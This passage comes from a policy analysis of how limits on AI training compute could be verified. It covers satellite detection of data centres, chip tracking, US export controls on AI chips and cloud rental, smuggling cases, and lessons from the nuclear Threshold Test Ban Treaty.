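| Miotti and colleagues, licence | About 100 | 100 times lower |
| Aguirre, licence | About 1,000 | 10 times lower |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | About 10,000 | The same |
| Aguirre, ban | About 100,000 | 10 times higher |
| Executive Order 14110, report | About 100,000 | 10 times higher |

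Foreign governments could use satellites to check compliance with the last two rules fairly well, as long as nobody went to great lengths to hide a site. They would need another source of information to check the rules in the top three rows.

A threshold that satellites can check may still be too high to serve the agreement's purpose. Under the MIRI assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year. That is 300 times the level at which the draft bans training, and three times California's threshold for a frontier model. Scher and colleagues therefore have good reason to choose a much lower number, but they can't rely on satellites to enforce it.

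### Could governments find the small sites themselves?

The drafters reply that satellites wouldn't have to find small clusters, because each government would search its own territory using domestic records, inspections and whistleblowers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, the draft also provides for interviews and for monitoring where AI researchers work.

This would probably work quite well for a government that wants to comply. Suppose a company in Ohio bought 40 H100s before the agreement and kept them in a warehouse. American officials could demand sales records from NVIDIA's distributors, compare them with the declarations, and send someone to look. The chips cost more than a million dollars, so an invoice, a customs entry or an insurance policy very likely exists. A few second-hand sales could break the paper trail, and officials would surely miss some clusters. But a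 company trying to hide its chips would face a government with legal powers over everyone it dealt with.

Undeclared data centres are much harder to find when the government itself is hiding them. Suppose a state moves 8,000 H100s into a disused part of an aluminium smelter. They would draw about 8 megawatts, which is easy to overlook at a smelter that uses hundreds. In a year they could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The state holds the domestic sales records and can alter them. International inspectors could demand to visit the smelter, but they would first need a reason to suspect it out of all the country's factories. An employee who disclosed the site would be revealing a state secret and might risk prison or death.

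The more people who know about a secret data centre, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing the site in a given year. A large site known to 500 people then has a 99 per cent chance of exposure within the year, a site known to 30 has a 26 per cent chance, and a small cluster known to three has a 3 per cent chance. If the government chooses loyal staff and frightens them, so that each person's chance of talking falls to 0.1 per cent, the chance of exposure for the 500-person site falls to 39 per cent. Small sites are therefore harder to find through informants as well as through satellites.

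The state might still be caught. Foreign suppliers would have their own records of the chips they had sold it, other governments might notice that well-known engineers had stopped publishing or changed jobs, and its rivals' spies would be looking. But these methods all depend on foreigners, whereas the records and inspections in the drafters' answer mostly depend on the state's own honesty.

So the 16-chip rule might be enforceable within a country whose government supports it, but other countries would have no good way to verify that support. For an agreement between the United States and China, verification is a more serious problem than domestic enforcement, because each country is likely to fear a secret state programme with thousands of chips more than a few dozen chips in the other's warehouses.

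### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies much less on satellite images, which it treats as a supplement to six other sources of assurance, called "layers".

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips record traces of what they do | Unsolved security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
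| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Inspectors compare power use and other measurements with declared work | They probably need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People may lie without being caught |
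| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, so several together would give a good deal of insurance. That seems plausible for a declared data centre, but less so for an undeclared one, where inspectors could not fit taps and sensors to the chips. The layers that use those devices would also need a reliable way of tracking chips. Otherwise the search depends on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, and Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

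The scheme is also meant for uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Baker and colleagues' optimism about verification, which already depends on years of further research, therefore doesn't carry over to the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips.

### Following chips instead of looking for buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reached a similar conclusion a year before Scher and his colleagues published the treaty draft. It recommends tracking chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Scher and Thiergart thought that secret sites might be hard to find and that developers would learn to train one model across several of them. A developer with 5,000 chips in each of four places could then do the work of a much larger site without having a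 large site that could be photographed.

One way to keep track of chips is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Governments could start doing this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

Alternatively, timing a chip's replies to servers around the world could show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but an owner who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Most existing chips would also need extra hardware. A chip that stopped answering would at least be a reason to investigate, although it might have broken.

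Both methods need a reliable count to start from. Where a country imported its chips, inspectors could compare its declaration with the seller's records. If those records showed 1.1 million chips and were accurate to within 5 per cent, as many as 55,000 could be missing without creating a clear discrepancy. That is enough for five sites of 10,000 chips, each large enough to break the draft's training ban in little more than a day. For chips that a country makes itself, such as Huawei's in China, the government that made the declaration would also control the seller's records.

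## Export controls on chips and rented computing

American export controls are the closest thing to an enforced definition of unauthorised computing. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send powerful AI chips to China, and since November 2026 it has set similar limits on Chinese companies that rent such chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants or refuses the licences. It claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, even outside the United States.

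### Chips built to fit under the limit

Under the first version of the rule, in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA's A100, with a TPP of 4,992, met both conditions. Within weeks NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but needed no licence because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar variant of the H100, followed.

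A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the agency adopted a new measure in its place, performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

Without this measure, a manufacturer could divide one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and connect them in the server. The new rule also sorted chips into two classes, which Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) describes as the strongest data-centre chips and weaker ones that can still train large AI systems.

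| Class | Either | Or |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest chips | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more |
| Weaker chips | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

NVIDIA then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is 32 short of the lower limit. Its chip measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, also just below the limit in the density test. BIS had partly anticipated this in its 2023 rule, which described a "gray zone" of chips that stayed within the numerical limits but defeated the rule's purpose, and required sellers to notify the agency before exporting them. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed an export licence.

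More recently the government has set the limit to suit particular products. In January 2026 BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the agency would consider applications to sell the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case, if the exporter met certain security requirements. The policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, just above the MI325X's 20,919.

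Officials can check a chip's TPP on its specification sheet before anyone sells it, which makes a TPP limit far easier to apply than a limit on training. But NVIDIA needed only weeks to design around the limit, and BIS took a year to fix the test. A limit on each chip also doesn't restrict how many chips a customer can buy. Enough chips just below the limit can make a cluster as fast as one built from banned chips, though it will be larger and less efficient.

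### The Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration also tried to control the quantity of chips exported. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). For many other countries, BIS would have presumed approval up to a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

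Companies wanting to build on a larger scale could have applied to become "validated end users", but the conditions BIS published limited where they could put their chips. A company with its headquarters in the United States or an allied country could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing outside that group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in Malaysia. American companies also had to keep at least half their computing at home, and every validated company had to account for the chips at each facility twice a year.

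The rule also controlled the parameters of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published them. A validated company needed permission to train such a model outside the allied group. It could fine-tune one there if this took no more than 25 per cent of the original training operations, and it could freely rent out computing for inference.

Chip makers immediately objected to the rule. In Mobile World Live's *SIA chief slates latest US AI chip curbs*, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that officials were rushing out a huge policy change days before a new president took office, without meaningful input from industry. NVIDIA warned of damage to economic growth and American leadership, and China's commerce ministry called the rule an obstacle to normal trade.

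The main duties were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. No government had to keep imports under a national cap, and no company had to prove that it kept at most 7 per cent of its chips in any one country, so nobody knows whether these limits could have worked.

BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. For a year and a half, the rule remained in the regulations although BIS had promised not to enforce it, and exporters could not be sure which of the older controls still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026 to settle one such doubt. The guidance confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, wherever the subsidiary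 was.

### Renting what one cannot buy

None of these rules clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting forbidden chips in someone else's data centre. Export controls developed around goods that cross borders, but when a company in Shenzhen rents an H100 in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service was not subject to its regulations. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

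The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, directly addresses renting. Under its central test, as described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

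ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, translates the threshold into about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of NVIDIA's more advanced chips. Both figures are right, because newer chips have a higher TPP. The National Law Review worked out how much hardware it takes to cross the line:

| NVIDIA hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
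|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The B300 shows a weakness in TPP as a unit. BIS rates a chip by whichever number format gives the highest TPP, and the B300 is exceptionally fast with 4-bit numbers. But 223 B300s are about as fast as 507 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A Chinese customer who trains in 16 bits would therefore reach the limit with a third less computing power on B300s than on H100s.

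The threshold is 47 times the MIRI draft's limit for undeclared clusters but less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer import each year. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. In five months, they could perform the 4 × 10^24 operations that MIRI attributes to DeepSeek's R1. So a Chinese laboratory that stayed under the 758-chip threshold could still train a model of that class, though it would fall a long way behind competitors with 100,000 chips.

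Since the threshold measures capacity, an operator mostly needs to know how many chips its restricted customers can use. It doesn't have to estimate utilisation, add up FLOP or work out whether a customer is training or running a model, the tasks that made every training threshold hard to apply.

### Whose customer is it?

The operator instead has to know who its customers are, which takes more than the name on the contract. A Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. According to Holland & Knight, the rule can also apply to a customer with no Chinese owner if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

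Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 400 H100s to a Chinese games company and 300 to a start-up in Singapore. Its records show restricted customers renting 400 chips, well below the limit. The operator then learns that a group in Beijing owns the start-up, which raises the total to 700. If the games company rents 100 more, the total reaches 800 and the operator needs a licence, even though no chip has moved and the customers are doing the same work as before.

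BIS regulates the operator by treating this change of use as a transfer of the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the duty can therefore apply to chips that a data centre installed long ago. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, suppliers who need no licence at the time of sale must warn the buyer that it may need one later.

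A supplier must also obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. An American official cannot search a data centre in Johor, but the presumption gives the operator a reason to answer, because it will want more chips and its supplier can't safely sell them without the information.

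Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The rule applies to anyone who already provides "significant" computing power but doesn't define "significant", which WilmerHale considers loose drafting. BIS presumably means the same 12 million TPP. BIS will judge each application individually, and ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year.

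A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from there. Buyers with an American parent company need no licence if the supplier reports the sales every month. This exemption doesn't cover the rule on renting, so an American cloud company in Malaysia must still count its Chinese customers, as other providers must.

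### What remains outside the rule

The oddest gap is in the United States. Chips in a Virginia data centre have not been exported, so a Chinese company can apparently rent as many as the owner will offer. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* saw the gap and several drafting errors as signs that officials had written the rule in a hurry.

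BIS also exempted computing that a customer uses only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. This exemption again raises the problem of working out what the chips are doing. DayOne runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor and earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which both recommends videos and develops frontier models. The supplier has to report any use of the exemption, but this is only a statement of what the customer intends.

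A third possibility is to split the work between sites. The threshold applies across "linked" data centres, meaning sites whose networks let them operate as one pool of computing. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by training one model on ten connected sites with 700 H100s each. If the sites run separate jobs for separate owners, though, they probably don't count together. Each operator would see only its own 700 chips and would have to take the customer's word for the rest.

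The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over cloud access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had called for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. BIS issued the rule although the bill had not become law, so a data-centre company with a large Chinese customer would have a serious argument against the rule in court.

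BIS also maintains that its 2023 regulations already prohibited some of this renting, where a restricted company bought the chips through someone else or used more than half of a data centre's computing. On that reading, such a lease was unauthorised from the start even if both parties and their lawyers thought it legal in 2024, and BIS advises anyone who broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review ridicules the idea that the prohibition had existed since 2023 without anybody noticing.

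### How much computing is rented or smuggled

Estimates of how much computing China rents are rough, and a single source's estimate can change quickly. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that rented computing made up more than a third of all the AI computing available to China. In November, using a new model, it estimated about a fifth. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast a quarter by the end of 2026, according to Singh (2026) in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

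Rented chips provide a larger share of China's computing in the big clusters needed to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk estimates that share at about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, but advises readers to treat such figures as illustrative.

Part of the evidence comes from Epoch AI's records of individual data centres. By ChinaTalk's count, sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Satellite images and permits are decent evidence of a building's capacity, but they don't identify the tenant, so researchers have to infer it from company filings and news reports, as with DayOne's unnamed customer. A wrong inference can misattribute hundreds of thousands of chips.

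According to ChinaTalk, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found signs in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories that they were developed on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and that American companies may not sell to China. Singh lists the laboratories as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group and reports that DePue announced the finding in a post on X. If DePue is right, export controls on the chips did not stop these laboratories from using them. But the finding doesn't show whether the laboratories rented the chips, which was arguably legal at the time, or used smuggled ones.

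Smuggling seems to supply China with less advanced computing than renting does. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that smuggled chips would supply 7 per cent of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027 and rented chips nearly a third, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Nobody has a good way to check the 7 per cent, since successful smuggling leaves no record. A ban on renting would probably raise that share, because companies that lose their leases will be willing to pay more for smuggled chips.

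### Smuggling cases

Criminal cases give a minimum figure for chip smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the Texas company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. President Trump said the same day that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. The smugglers were still guilty because they had no licence, but other exporters could soon apply for one to send H200s to China.

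Later allegations involve far larger sums. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of servers, made by the Californian company Super Micro, to China through intermediaries. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at roughly $31,000 each, the price MIRI used for its 16-chip limit, although servers with newer chips cost more.

The November rule arose from a case involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that runs data centres in Malaysia. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) puts its purchases of NVIDIA chips at more than $4.8 billion over two years, while ChinaTalk cites reports of at least $7.5 billion. American officials have confirmed a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. Although a known customer had made these large purchases from a closely watched chip maker, the government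 still hadn't established where the chips had gone or who was using them.

Some American politicians want chips to transmit their location. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* lists a Senate proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips to make sure they don't reach forbidden places, and The Tech Portal cites reports that officials have already hidden trackers in some shipments. Tracking could help a great deal against smuggling. If a chip licensed for Malaysia sends a signal from Shenzhen, that is strong evidence that someone has diverted it. Tracking wouldn't help with renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner declared it to be.

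### Can operators police their customers?

A data-centre operator has each customer's contract, bank details and a record of how many chips the customer can use, none of which a satellite or power meter can show. That should be enough to identify a large, well-known customer. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied openly for licences for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

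Customers who lie about who owns them are harder to catch. If a shell company in Singapore names a local businessman as its owner, the operator may find nothing in the public registers to contradict it. The presumption against data centres that refuse to answer does not apply to those that pass on a false answer in good faith. An operator that earns most of its revenue from one customer also has little reason to investigate that customer. Banks have had to identify the real owners of their customers for decades, and criminals still launder money through them despite large compliance departments and heavy fines.

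Enforcement is easier when rented computing is concentrated in a few places. According to ChinaTalk, three data centres in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas computing that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Officials could examine the leases at three sites quite thoroughly. However, the figure covers only the sites Epoch AI knows about, and tenants who want to avoid attention can spread their computing across more sites.

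Large companies have already changed their behaviour without being caught in a violation. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after American officials expressed concern. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to certify for themselves that a Chinese customer's design is harmless, so TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused some shipments, including to phone makers such as Xiaomi, even though the rule is about data centres. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers too, because the rule gives automatic trust only to designers from listed countries, and Israel is not on the list.

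In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 per cent of China's rented computing that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rented computing would therefore gain the United States five or six months. About half the model's uncertainty comes from the rule's actual reach, which depends on BIS. BIS's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, wording that WilmerHale took as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

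### Objections from China and from industry

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry asked for talks but threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

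The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit. When a Malaysian company rents computing in Malaysia to a Chinese one, neither has agreed to American law, and the transaction may be perfectly legal where it takes place. Yudkowsky's "rogue datacenter" raised the same difficulty, since it broke a rule that its owner's government had never accepted. The United States answers that the chips come with conditions, and a company that dislikes them can buy other chips. That is reasonable for hardware bought after the rule took effect, but weaker for hardware bought years earlier, when BIS was advising that cloud services were outside its control.

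The Tech Portal reports that NVIDIA lobbied against the rule before it appeared, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. NVIDIA wants to sell chips, but its argument has some merit. The share price of Semiconductor Manufacturing International, a Chinese chip maker, rose by as much as 9 per cent after the announcement because investors expected Chinese developers to buy more domestic chips. Those chips would be in China, where American officials can't require a data centre to answer questions about its customers before it gets them.

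### Evidence about people

The rest of American policy increasingly approves or forbids users by name. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) describes a July 2026 rule that lets eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, receive advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates without a licence. The Emirati company G42 can do the same for 270 days, but must then become a "U.S. company" or apply to keep the privilege. Two identical data centres in Abu Dhabi, running identical models, can therefore differ in legal status because they have different owners.

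To enforce a rule like this, an official needs share registers, leases, bank transfers and perhaps a former employee who knows whom the company really works for. This evidence would not show whether a training run had stopped below 10^24 FLOP. The methods for recognising training would not identify the customer either, since a chip draws the same power whether the customer is in Shenzhen or Seattle. A treaty body could borrow the chip definitions and the customer checks, and the rule that silence counts against the data centre would be worth copying. But BIS can apply that rule because American companies control the supply of chips in demand worldwide, and it does not try to limit what those companies train in the United States. A treaty to limit training would have to cover that training too. In China, it would apply to data centres full of Chinese chips, whose owners would lose nothing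 if an American supplier refused to sell to them.

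## Earlier limits that were set before they could be verified

Nobody can yet verify most of the proposed limits on computing, so setting the numbers now may be a mistake. Governments faced the same choice with nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of a treaty because they couldn't agree on how to check for them. In 1974 they capped the size of underground tests, although neither could measure the other's tests accurately.

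### The treaty that left out underground tests

Talks on banning all nuclear tests began in Geneva in 1958. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* explains that they failed because the Soviet Union would not accept the verification procedures that the United States and Britain thought necessary. Underground tests were the hardest to police, since monitors had to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and it came into force two months later.

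Both superpowers kept testing underground. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the treaties of the 1970s, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that between 1969 and 1973 the United States set off seven explosions larger than 150 kilotons and the Soviet Union set off 18. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The 1963 treaty banned underground tests only if they spread radioactive debris across a border, and the two countries repeatedly accused each other of breaking that rule.

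A computing treaty could likewise cover only sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites can find fairly reliably if nobody is hiding them. But the 1963 treaty was valuable even though testing continued, because moving tests underground kept most of the fallout out of the air. Moving a training run to a smaller cluster has no such benefit, because the resulting model is the same.

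### A treaty with a blank space for the number

In 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wanted a treaty to sign at their Moscow summit that July. Negotiators wrote the text in about three weeks, and the final copy went to the summit with the limit left blank. Soviet officials had originally wanted a quota for each size of nuclear test, such as one or two above 1,000 kilotons and three or four of 500 kilotons. Their delegation dropped the idea, partly because it would have required stricter monitoring than the Soviet Union would accept.

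Accounts differ on how the leaders arrived at 150 kilotons. Timerbaev relies on a former American official, who told him at a reception in 1984 that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister had settled on 200, and Nixon had then insisted on 150. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised this to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower.

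Van der Vink and Paine think the main attraction of the 150-kiloton limit was that it hardly affected the American weapons programme. Neither account suggests that anyone chose it because it was easy to verify.

The limit did not apply until 31 March 1976, and both countries used the interval to test large weapons. The United States tested warheads two to seven times more powerful than the limit would allow, and obtained the data it needed for its next generation of missiles. A computing treaty announced in advance could set off a similar rush, since companies would want to finish their largest training runs before the ban. The MIRI draft would strengthen that incentive because it lets people keep using any model that already exists.

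Negotiators then spent another 18 months on "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union used for jobs such as creating underground gas stores. A device for digging a cavern could also serve as a weapon, and the negotiators found no practical way to tell the two kinds of explosion apart. They classified explosions by location instead, so any explosion at a test site counted as a weapons test and peaceful ones had to take place elsewhere. Timerbaev admits that a country could still have disguised a weapons test as a peaceful explosion. A computing treaty could similarly treat all work at certain sites as training, but inspectors would still have to recognise training everywhere else.

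### Measuring an explosion from another continent

The United States estimated the size, or yield, of Soviet tests from the seismic waves that reached its instruments abroad. The conversion had this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

A and B are constants fitted to explosions of known yield, in this case American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much more of the energy than the cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looked larger than an identical one in Nevada. American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, it gave 300 kilotons.

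Even with the right correction, individual measurements varied. Officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, twice the legal limit.

Van der Vink and Paine answer that a country that cheated could not rely on low readings. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and a country developing a weapon would need several tests. If the errors follow the distribution van der Vink and Paine describe, ten tests of 200 kilotons would have about a 74 per cent chance of producing at least one reading above 300, so repeated cheating was risky. But ten legal tests of exactly 150 kilotons would also have a 22 per cent chance of producing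 such a reading, so a single high reading could not prove cheating.

Seismologists could have reduced the random error by combining different types of wave. With n independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, the combined factor is:

2^(1/√n)

Three methods would reduce it to about 1.5. Correcting the error caused by geology required explosions of known yield at the Soviet site.

### Fourteen years of accusations

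American monitors began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit applied. In 1977 a scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting for geology, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Timerbaev counts 13 American inquiries about possible violations by early 1985, and eight Soviet inquiries about American tests. Through most of the 1980s the US government also publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact and used them to argue against signing arms agreements before securing verification.

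The charges were very probably wrong. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed them on a failure to allow properly for geology. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, as did about as many American tests measured the same way. Van der Vink directed that study, so his later article doesn't confirm it independently. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had also concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

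The treaty required each country to give the other the yields of its past tests after ratification, which would have helped correct the error that geology caused in yield estimates. The Senate delayed ratification partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, so the exchange did not take place until June 1988.

President Ronald Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests. CORRTEX put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, while the Soviet news agency gave a seismic estimate of 140. Timerbaev later cited a Russian official's figure of 180. The State Department insisted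 that the test was within the limit.

In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test that September, very close to the measurements at the site.

In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new rules that allowed on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and inspection of those above 35. Both thresholds were far below the treaty's limit. Similarly, monitoring under the MIRI draft would begin at a hundredth of the amount of computing at which training is banned. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed.

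Van der Vink and Paine blame the delay mainly on officials who opposed a complete test ban and exaggerated the uncertainty to avoid one. Both favoured further limits on testing, but they cite a former Reagan defence official who wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues valued CORRTEX because discussing it used up time and it couldn't help verify a complete ban.

Even so, the limit seems to have worked. The two countries carried out about 500 tests between 1976 and 1990, and there is no good evidence that either deliberately exceeded 150 kilotons. An imperfectly verified limit can restrain governments that have decided to respect it, although by 1976 neither country had much need for larger tests.

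### How far the test ban resembles a limit on computing

Seismometers all over the world detect a 150-kiloton explosion, so the superpowers argued about the size of tests that everybody knew had taken place. A training run in a disused smelter produces no such signal, and foreign governments might not know it had happened. A treaty body would therefore have to deal with suspicions that a building was being used for training, as well as disputed measurements.

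Identifying AI workloads poses a problem much like the geology one, though. When Kimpson applied a published classifier to recordings from a different experiment, it labelled ordinary inference as training. An inspectorate that developed its methods on American NVIDIA clusters could make the same mistake with Huawei chips in China, and would need recordings of known work on those chips to correct it. False alarms could also have worse consequences than in the 1980s, when they led to protests and a delayed treaty, because the MIRI draft allows military attacks in extreme cases.

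The 1974 treaty came with an understanding that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. This allowed for weapon designers' inability to predict yields exactly. An AI developer can stop a training run before its total computation reaches the limit, so there would be less reason to excuse an overrun under a computing treaty. Such a treaty would still need a rule for errors in estimating the total.

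### When ordinary computers became supercomputers

Before the United States restricted AI chips, it restricted exports of high-performance computers. It rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and required a licence above a certain level for countries such as China and Russia. The government raised that level repeatedly:

| Date | Level in MTOPS | Reason or occasion |
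|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 | – |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for most exports | A Stanford study of what foreign suppliers could offer |
| By late 2000 | 28,000 | Further presidential revisions, including in July 1999 and February 2000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000, up from 85,000 | Powerful servers were about to become widely available |
| December 2003 | 190,000 in the control list, up from 28,000 | To match a list agreed by exporting countries |
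| 2006 | New unit | Exporting countries had adopted a different measure in December 2005 |

From January 1996 to January 2002 the level rose 95-fold, doubling about every 11 months. IT World Canada reported that the last increase was made in anticipation of servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. If such a server rated about 190,000 MTOPS, each processor contributed almost 6,000, about three times the level at which a whole computer had required a licence in 1996.

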